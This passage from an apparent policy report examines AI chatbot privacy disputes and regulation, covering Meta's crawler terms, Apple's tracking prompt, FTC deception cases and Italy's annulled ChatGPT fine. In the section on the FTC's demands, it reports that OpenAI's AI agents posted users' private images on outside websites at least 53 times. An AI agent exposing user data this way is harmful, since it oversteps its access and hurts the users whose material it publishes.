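Meta's defence rested largely on robots.txt, which publishers can use to block each of its five crawlers by name. 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out what Meta tells website owners about them:

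| Crawler | Main use | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Training AI models and indexing | Yes |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improving search results in Meta AI | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalAds | Improving ads and business products | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Opening links when a user asks | Not always |
| FacebookExternalHit | Previewing links that people share | Not always, during security checks |

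In principle, a newspaper could block the training crawler and let in the one for ads. Coffey answered that publishers need the ads crawler for their advertising to work, and that the terms didn't limit what Meta could do with the pages it collected. Her argument was stronger, because Meta can change a help page whenever it likes, whereas a publisher would have agreed to the terms as a contract. If Meta had no plans to use news sites for AI, it could easily have said so in the contract.

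On October 23, Meta postponed the terms to November 20. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said the delay followed discussions with the company.

Norwegian publishers took Meta to court anyway, complaining that it was using their investments to develop AI services that compete directly with them, according to Digital Journal's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026). The Oslo District Court ruled for the industry on October 28, according to *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), a notice from the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), which backed the case. EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) reports that ten media companies brought the case and that the order lasts until a final ruling. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Meta delays new business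 terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), puts the number of companies at 180, which may include those that supported the case without formally bringing it.

The association's chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant and that its terms were unreasonable. The order was temporary, so a full hearing could still lead to a different ruling. On the day of the ruling, Stone promised to consult the industry before making any changes, even if that took until after November 20.

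The CMA opened a formal investigation into Meta on October 30. It was concerned that Meta might use businesses' content in its products, including AI features, without giving them a choice about whether or how it did so (CMA, 2026). The authority must first establish that Meta is dominant in a relevant UK market and then that its terms abuse that position. It had decided neither point and planned to gather evidence until January 2027. *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta said it welcomed the chance to explain its approach.

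The toughest order came on November 3, when a São Paulo court told Meta to stop collecting Brazilian media content to train AI and suspended the disputed terms, according to The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026). The court also barred Meta from penalising the outlets and set a fine of one million reais for each day it disobeys. In *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (2026), written for the Brazilian newspaper association that helped bring the case, Gama calls the decision the first known ruling for a coalition of media associations against the new rules.

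Two days later Meta took down the draft and paused the changes indefinitely. The existing terms stayed in force, and Southern's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) points out that the ad terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. The pause also didn't end the British case, because the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026) covers existing terms as well as revised ones.

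On November 18 Meta said it would hear objections, rewrite the terms, and then discuss the new draft with publishers and regulators in early 2027. 日本時事新聞 notes that Meta gave no new starting date and didn't say which clauses it would change.

Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission, Meta had implicitly admitted that it needed permission to use creative works in its products. That seems too strong, since companies trying to avoid a lawsuit often ask for rights they think they already have. But her argument shows that broad terms can be risky for the company that writes them, even if they never take effect.

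### Privacy in a case about dominance

The publishers relied on competition law, which limits how a dominant company can treat the people and businesses that depend on it. An earlier German case against Meta established that a competition authority can also consider privacy.

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other companies' websites with people's Facebook accounts unless users freely agreed. Facebook had required everyone who used it to accept this. The authority reasoned that people accepted because they had no comparable network to move to, and that imposing these terms, which broke the GDPR, was therefore an abuse of Facebook's dominance. It also said the extra data gave Facebook an advantage over rivals, who couldn't collect anything similar.

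Facebook replied that it was popular but not dominant, because more than 40% of German social media users didn't use it. It also argued that under the GDPR, data protection authorities are responsible for judging data practices, and that the one responsible for Facebook was in Ireland.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the second argument in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. It held that a competition authority may find that a company has broken the GDPR when it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. But the authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and can't contradict a decision one of them has already made. The court also said that access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so competition authorities that ignored data protection rules would miss part of how those companies compete.

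Under the ruling, a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance makes that harder to prove. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need and still get an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Meta withdrew its German appeal in October 2024, after changing its settings to give users more control over whether it combined their data.

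Meta relied on the words about a fee when it began offering Europeans a paid version without ads. The European Commission found that this choice broke the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms. In December 2025 Meta agreed to let users share less data and see ads that are less personalised instead, according to Bloomberg's *EU Says Meta to Give Users Choice on Personalized Ads Under DMA* (2025).

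The German case could matter more than an ordinary privacy complaint to a company with a large share of the chatbot market. If an authority found ChatGPT dominant, it could ask whether users had a real choice about training or ads. Such a case would be harder to bring against a smaller service with identical terms, because its users could more easily leave.

### Apple's tracking prompt

A company can also break competition law while protecting privacy. The French and Italian authorities both reached this conclusion about Apple's App Tracking Transparency, the prompt that cost Meta so much in 2022.

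In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million over its tracking prompt. It accepted that the prompt's aim was legitimate but found that the way Apple carried it out was neither necessary nor proportionate. The prompt didn't give people enough information for valid consent under European privacy law, so app makers had to show a second request of their own. As a result, users had to say yes twice to allow tracking but could refuse it by saying no once.

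Apple also made no equivalent request for personalised ads in its own apps until late 2021, and even then users saw only one prompt. The French authority thought small publishers suffered most, because they have less data of their own and depend on other companies to target ads. It noted that France's data protection authority had suggested modest changes that would have made a single prompt enough.

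Italy's authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025 on similar grounds. It concluded that Apple had imposed the double request on developers without negotiation, and that one request would have protected users just as well.

Apple said it was disappointed by the French decision and pointed out that the authority hadn't ordered any specific change to the prompt. It said it would appeal in Italy, where it accused the authority of favouring advertising companies and data brokers over users. It has also argued that the prompt applies to every developer, including Apple. Formally it does, but Apple defines tracking as combining data from different companies, which it doesn't need to do because it has so much data from its own App Store.

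The prompt seems to protect people. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) found that after Apple introduced it, fraud complaints fell in American areas with more iPhone users, relative to other areas. The prompt also seems to have helped Apple's business. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's search ads accounted for 58% of the iPhone app downloads that came from clicking an ad, up from 17% a year earlier. The French and Italian decisions concern the second request rather than the first, so they are compatible with both findings.

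### Elon Musk and ChatGPT on the iPhone

Competitors, as well as regulators, can raise privacy objections. On June 10, 2024, Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, but by then he was suing it and had started a competitor, xAI. He called Apple's plan "an unacceptable security violation". He said that he would ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating system, and that visitors would have to leave theirs at the door.

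Musk was right that a question sent to ChatGPT leaves Apple's protected servers, but his posts wrongly suggested that OpenAI would have access to the phone itself. Apple said that Siri would ask before sending anything. Apple also said that, for people who hadn't signed in to ChatGPT, it would hide their IP addresses and OpenAI wouldn't store their requests. OpenAI's ordinary policies would apply to those who had signed in.

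About six weeks later, users of X noticed that a setting allowing xAI to train Grok on their public posts was already on. In August 2025 X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, this time complaining that only ChatGPT benefited from billions of prompts typed on iPhones, which made it hard for Grok to catch up. Apple replied that its deal with OpenAI wasn't exclusive, and OpenAI called the lawsuit part of a pattern of harassment.

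In 2024 Musk objected to iPhone users' questions going to an AI company. That is hard to reconcile with his companies' complaint in 2025 that his own AI company wasn't getting those questions.

### Telling a privacy argument from a commercial one

Almost everyone in these disputes had money at stake, so a commercial motive isn't reason enough to dismiss an argument. It is more useful to ask what would happen to people's data if the side making it won.

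If Musk's companies won their lawsuit, more iPhone users might send their questions to Grok, which trains on chats by default. Users would have more choice but no more privacy. The Norwegian publishers wanted Meta to respect their refusals and to use journalism in AI only after a separate, paid agreement. This is a reasonable demand about property and bargaining power, but a publisher that accepted payment could let Meta copy the same pages, including any reader comments. By contrast, the German order was a privacy measure, even though it also weakened Meta's position against its rivals, because it let Facebook users refuse something they had previously had to accept.

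The strength of a privacy argument can depend on the remedy requested, even within one case. Apple has a good privacy argument against an advertiser that wants its tracking prompt removed, because removing it would reduce users' privacy. Its argument is much weaker against an advertiser that wants a single prompt with enough information for valid consent, which would give users the same privacy with less inconvenience.

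Another useful check is whether a company follows the rule it wants for others. Apple didn't at first ask permission for its own personalised ads, and Musk's company turned on training without asking. Such hypocrisy suggests that the critic would abandon the principle if following it hurt business. It doesn't make the criticism false, though, and a user who was worried about ChatGPT in 2024 had some reason to be.

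When a company says its critics have misunderstood it, the simplest check is whether it will put its explanation into the contract. In the next draft of its commercial terms, Meta could limit crawling to information about products for sale and promise to obey robots.txt. If it leaves out both, publishers will have good reason to think it wants their pages for something else.

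## What regulators and courts have done

The legal risk a privacy promise creates for a company depends on where its customers live. American law mostly punishes companies for doing something other than what they said, while EU law requires a lawful reason for using personal data, whatever the company has said.

If a company tells users that nobody will ever read their messages and a contractor then reads them, US law would probably treat the company's statement as deceptive. If the company had said that staff "may" read messages, the same reading would usually be legal. In the EU, the company would have to justify the reading in both cases and tell users about it clearly. Users could also ask for a copy of their data, object to its use, or demand that the company erase it.

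An American company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. In the EU that doesn't help much.

### Deception law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and the agency doesn't have to prove the company meant to lie. The FTC had brought 32 legal actions over privacy and data security by May 2011.

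In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that they must keep their commitments wherever they make them, including in promotional material and online marketplaces. A Super Bowl commercial can therefore create the same liability as a clause in a privacy policy. Presumably, an app-store label can too, such as the one on which Microsoft stated that Copilot collects no data.

Leaving something out can also be deceptive. FTC staff gave the example of a photo app whose maker said it wouldn't use facial recognition unless people turned it on, which was true only in some places. OpenAI's heading "Your chats stay private" raises a similar question, because the text beneath it is about advertisers, and OpenAI's own staff can still read chats. OpenAI explains that access in its privacy policy, but the FTC post warns companies against burying disclosures behind links or in fine print.

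The post also mentions that the FTC has made companies delete models and algorithms they built with unlawfully obtained data. This unusual penalty could cost a leading AI company far more than a fine, since the company might have to retrain a model from scratch. So far the FTC has used the penalty only on much less valuable systems.

A month later, FTC staff addressed companies that want to train AI on data they collected under stricter terms. They wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its terms and tell customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". They cited two earlier cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, began sharing customers' data after promising not to, and a genetic testing company widened the range of businesses that could receive data it already held.

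Anthropic's August 2025 change looks fairly safe by this standard, because it was neither hidden nor retroactive. A regulator could still object that the training switch was on by default, because FTC staff also want companies to get express consent before using data in new ways.

OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to narrow its July promise about medical records is a harder case. The change is probably legal if the new rule applies only to later conversations and OpenAI told the people affected. If OpenAI also used conversations from between July and November, it would have done roughly what Gateway did, but nothing public suggests that it has.

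### How the FTC enforces a broken promise

The two warnings are staff guidance rather than law, and the FTC's leadership has changed since. Common Dreams reports that the agency removed other posts about AI from the same period after Andrew Ferguson became chair in 2025. But under Ferguson, the FTC still sues companies over broken privacy promises.

In March 2026, the FTC accused the dating app OkCupid of violating its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data. OkCupid's founders had invested in the company, which PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) identifies as Clarifai. Clarifai was developing image recognition systems and needed pictures to train them.

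The settlement came about 12 years after OkCupid allegedly shared the photos in 2014. OkCupid paid nothing, and a penalty of zero won't deter a company even if it is likely to get caught. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) calls the case the first privacy action under the deception law since Ferguson took over, and notes that, unlike many earlier settlements, this one doesn't require a compliance programme.

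OkCupid is, however, under an order to stop misrepresenting its practices. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had broken that order.

State and private lawsuits can cost a company more than a first FTC case. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. That September, a federal jury in San Francisco awarded about $425 million to about 98 million Google users, or little more than $4 each. Google had kept collecting data from their use of other companies' apps after they turned off a tracking setting.

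The San Francisco case is a warning to chatbot companies. All the large ones that train on chats describe what their settings do, and a setting that does less than users reasonably expect can mislead millions of people. The rule that a thumbs-up overrides an opt-out is risky for this reason, even though OpenAI discloses it.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations.

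Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The demands mostly concern security incidents and safeguards but also ask for marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. If the FTC obtains both, it can check the companies' advertising against their internal documents, which customers can't do.

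One of the incidents does involve people's chats. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other companies' websites at least 53 times, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). The agents took the images from a training dataset that included prompts from the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Images from people who had opted out of training should not have been in the dataset unless one of the exceptions applied.

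Before this, the main privacy worry about training was that a model might repeat what it had memorised. The 53 cases show a more direct risk, that something with access to the company's stored collection of users' material will publish part of it. OpenAI had told users that it might train on their images, so the FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the company had overstated how well it protected those images.

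On October 26 the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) suggests this supports Anthropic's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is weak, because OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and the FTC said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, although it didn't name them.

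Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Companies about to sell shares have good legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that these outcomes are likely. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a privacy promise.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but the GDPR still applied because it covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations.

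Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users. On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a series of changes, and ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with several improvements. Within weeks, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. The company might have added some of these eventually, but the timing suggests that the Garante at least made it act sooner. The block, which lasted about four weeks in one country, may therefore have done more for ChatGPT users than anything that followed.

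The case continued. In January 2024 the Garante formally notified OpenAI of its alleged violations, and in November it issued its decision, Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). According to the judgment that the Tribunale di Roma (2026) later gave on it, the Garante found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach;
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it started;
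- explained its data use poorly in its privacy policy;
- released ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages;
- failed to carry out the publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

None of these findings depended on a privacy promise OpenAI had made. The Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites explaining how ChatGPT uses data.

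OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision.

### Why the fine fell

The court accepted OpenAI's first argument, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the data breach. On February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Italian proceedings began, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised that subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

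The Garante had tried to follow the rule by dividing the case. It sent Ireland the files on violations it thought were ongoing and kept the files on violations it thought had ended before February 2024. It argued that OpenAI had no EU establishment when those earlier violations took place, so every national authority could act.

The Tribunale di Roma rejected this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, if a company creates an EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority there, and only a final decision fixes which authority is in charge. The court also pointed out that the opinion says it concerns "mainly" continuing violations, which doesn't mean "only" those.

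The judge, Damiana Colla, also reasoned on practical grounds that an authority should know whether it has power over a case before it examines the facts. Under the Garante's approach, an authority would first have to decide whether each violation had ended, and several authorities could end up with parts of the same case. The court noted that other national authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

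After that, the court didn't need to consider OpenAI's other nine arguments. It didn't decide whether OpenAI had trained its models unlawfully, misled its users or failed to report the breach. OpenAI welcomed the ruling and restated its commitment to privacy, according to Devdiscourse's *Rome Court Overturns €15 Million Fine on OpenAI*. The ruling doesn't support OpenAI's claim to that commitment, though the Garante's findings have no legal force.

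The court didn't publish its reasons until May 28. PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

### Whether Ireland can take over the case

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the old violations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's analysis, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), assumes the Irish authority will deal with them, so the file "merely changes hands".

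In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) doubt that Ireland's data protection authority can punish OpenAI for what it did before it was established there. A lead authority gets its power from a company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. The clearest example is the data breach, which OpenAI had to report within 72 hours. That deadline passed before the Irish subsidiary existed, so no authority can punish a failure to report it on time if Italy has lost that power and Ireland never had it.

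Christakis and Monga also accuse the court of erasing the distinction between finished and continuing violations "without examining it". That is a little unfair, since the judgment gives several reasons for rejecting it. But the court didn't explain how Ireland would gain power over conduct that had already ended, which is the more important gap. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

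The Rome court's ruling could help other companies. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no EU establishment and so no lead authority. Under the court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country and got it recognised a month before the first fine, all the pending cases would have to move there.

This is only a partial escape. The office has to be genuine, and the lead authority could still punish violations that continued after it opened, so a company that kept training its models without a legal basis would only change regulators. The judgment also mentions an exception for urgent measures, so a national authority could still order a temporary ban like the one in 2023. The ruling therefore makes it easier for Italy to block a chatbot temporarily than to fine the company that makes it.

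### The Replika fine

PPC Land calls the annulled penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed on the launch of a generative AI product. The claim would be false without the word "launch", because the Garante fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025.

The Cross-Border Data Forum article makes a narrower claim. It describes the OpenAI decision as the only final one in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public, which it gives as November 2022 to March 2023 for ChatGPT. Replika's fine doesn't contradict this, because Replika had been available since 2017. The article's title, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", omits the qualification.

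The two cases were otherwise very similar. The Garante blocked Replika in February 2023, about two months before it blocked ChatGPT. It later found that Luka had lacked a legal basis for using people's data, explained its practices poorly and had no effective age check, although Luka said the service wasn't for children. These were also three of the Garante's main complaints against OpenAI.

The same authority pursued OpenAI and Luka over much the same complaints. OpenAI got its fine annulled solely because it had an Irish subsidiary. Luka couldn't use that argument because it had no recognised EU establishment.

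### How much fines cost

The Italian fine of about $17 million is roughly 0.03% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which Fortune reported in December 2026 was about $50 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the amount of the fine about every three hours.

In 2024 OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the relevant period. That would put its Italian revenue at less than €1 million. The comparisons with Italian and worldwide revenue are both accurate, but the worldwide one is a better guide to whether a fine will change a global company's behaviour.

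The GDPR allows much larger fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. On revenue of $50 billion, 4% is $2 billion. The law uses turnover for the previous financial year rather than an annualised rate, so the limit for OpenAI today would be lower.

No authority has imposed a GDPR fine close to $2 billion. The largest so far is the €1.2 billion that Ireland fined Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, which Meta is still appealing. Ireland also fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over location data and gave it six months to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). Google challenged the fine in court in November (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*).

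Companies rarely pay such fines quickly. In Ireland, a court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the authority has received barely €20 million (about 0.4%) of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it has imposed. LinkedIn's €310 million fine dates from October 2024, and two years later Ireland's Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in the case, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

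In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed how far the company was at fault. PPC Land cites an estimate that companies have overturned or are contesting nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018.

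A chatbot company weighing the benefits of collecting data against the risk of a European fine would therefore have to discount the fine heavily. Regulators might never impose it, and if they did, the company could spend years in court and might not have to pay.

### Blocks, pauses and late launches

A company that loses access to a market loses users immediately, and an appeal may come too late to win them back. At the start of 2025, the Garante restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, whose app had reached millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the Garante that they didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to them. The restriction was still in force in March 2026.

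South Korea handled DeepSeek differently. In February 2025 the country's privacy authority had new downloads suspended, but existing users could keep using the app. The authority later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent. DeepSeek admitted partly neglecting Korean law, appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed at the end of April.

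DeepSeek's nationality and product were the same in both countries. The biggest difference was how the company responded, which suggests that cooperating with a regulator can help a company a great deal.

In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan, several South Korean ministries and American states including Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from government devices. They acted mainly on security grounds, out of concern that China's government could obtain the data. No privacy policy would fully answer this concern, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. The bans cover a small share of possible users, but they rule DeepSeek's own service out of government contracts and may discourage other cautious employers from using it.

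American companies have faced delays in Europe as well:

- In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, after the Irish authority said it hadn't received enough information. Bard arrived in July, almost four months after its American launch.
- In June 2024 Meta agreed with the Irish authority to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said it couldn't launch its assistant there for the time being, and the assistant arrived only in March 2025.
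- In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop using the data at issue, and the case ended in September.

Meta resumed its plan in May 2025, after a pause of nearly a year. By then it had improved its notices, made it easier for people to object, and added measures to remove identifying details. The Cross-Border Data Forum article calls this a success for regulation without fines, and it probably is, because users got better protection than they would have from a fine that Meta was still contesting years later.

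X's settlement was less lasting. It covered posts that X had collected over about three months in 2024, and in April 2025 the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened another, about sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. Both inquiries could end in fines of up to 4% of turnover, whether or not X had promised to act differently.

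Late European launches can have causes other than privacy law. When Apple held back several AI features in the EU in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A company may also launch in its home market first because that is simpler. The cases of Bard and Meta are stronger evidence that privacy law delayed a launch, because the regulator's involvement is on record.

### What determines a company's exposure

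The European and Korean cases are easier to compare side by side:

| Company and authority | Main complaint | EU establishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | Legal basis, transparency, breach notice, age checks | None at launch; Ireland from February 2024 | Blocked for about four weeks; €15 million fine, annulled |
| Luka (Replika), Italy | Legal basis, transparency, age checks | None | Blocked; €5 million fine |
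| DeepSeek, Italy | Compliance with the GDPR | None | Still restricted in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Sending data abroad without consent | Not relevant | No new downloads for about ten weeks |
| Meta, Ireland | Training on public posts | Ireland | Paused for almost a year, then resumed with changes |
| X, Ireland | Training on public posts | Ireland | Stopped using some data; inquiry opened later |

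Every case in the table began with something the company did with personal data or failed to tell people. But these practices don't explain the results very well, since OpenAI and Luka had similar faults and very different outcomes. They also don't explain why some companies are missing from the table. Anthropic has trained on consumer chats by default since 2025, as OpenAI does, yet none of these cases concerns it.

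Where a company is established has a clearer effect. Italy blocked a service from each of the three companies that had no recognised EU establishment when an authority first acted. The two companies based in Ireland, Meta and X, dealt with one regulator, which negotiated or went to court over their training plans and left their existing products running. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and Meta and X were also asked to stop only activities they could stop without closing a service. Still, a chatbot company that wants to avoid sudden national bans has an obvious reason to open an Irish office. ADVANT Nctm advises companies to treat the choice of country as a way to manage risk.

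Popular services seem to attract regulators, who acted against both DeepSeek and ChatGPT within months of their becoming famous. But a large company can afford years of appeals, and a €5 million fine probably hurt Luka much more than a €15 million fine hurt OpenAI.

A company's nationality matters most for DeepSeek, because the device bans were about China rather than any particular setting in the app. It is hard to judge whether Europeans treat American companies more harshly than their own, because nearly all the popular chatbots are American or Chinese.

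In the United States, a company's legal risk depends much more on what it has claimed. Meta's statement that "no one" can read an Incognito Chat is among the strongest privacy claims any chatbot company makes. If the system works, the claim is both true and attractive to users. If a hidden fault let Meta's staff read messages, the FTC could point to a simple claim that the fault contradicted. The FTC would have much less to base a case on if a company had promised only to take "reasonable steps".

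This means American law can discourage the claims customers would find most useful. The law also makes those claims more believable, because a company that makes one accepts a risk that rivals avoid by making vaguer claims. After the OkCupid settlement, though, customers may doubt that the risk is very large.

### Proposed EU rules on AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to develop and run AI systems with personal data.

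Companies can already rely on legitimate interest if they pass a three-part test. The interest must be lawful and specific, such as building a better assistant. The data must be necessary for it, so a company fails if it could do the job as well with less personal data. And the interests of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the company's. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board confirmed that this test can apply to AI training, in an opinion Ireland had requested during Meta's pause. A German court accepted a similar argument in May 2025, when it refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts.

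The proposed change would therefore make an existing argument safer to rely on rather than create a new permission. It would keep the balancing of interests and give people an unconditional right to object. A more important part of the package would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might fall outside the GDPR for a company that couldn't realistically identify the person. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition.

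The personal data proposals were not law by the summer, and PPC Land described them in June as still under negotiation. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that the EU reached a political deal in May on the AI Act, a separate law on AI systems. The EU has also adopted a regulation that will set deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases from April 2027, which may reduce some of the delays in Ireland.

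If the training rule passes, companies that train on chats will face less legal risk in Europe, and a company that doesn't will lose part of its current advantage there. The right to object could still affect how companies design their opt-outs. Google makes Gemini users give up saved chats to keep their chats out of training, and a regulator might reasonably ask whether the right to object is unconditional under those terms.
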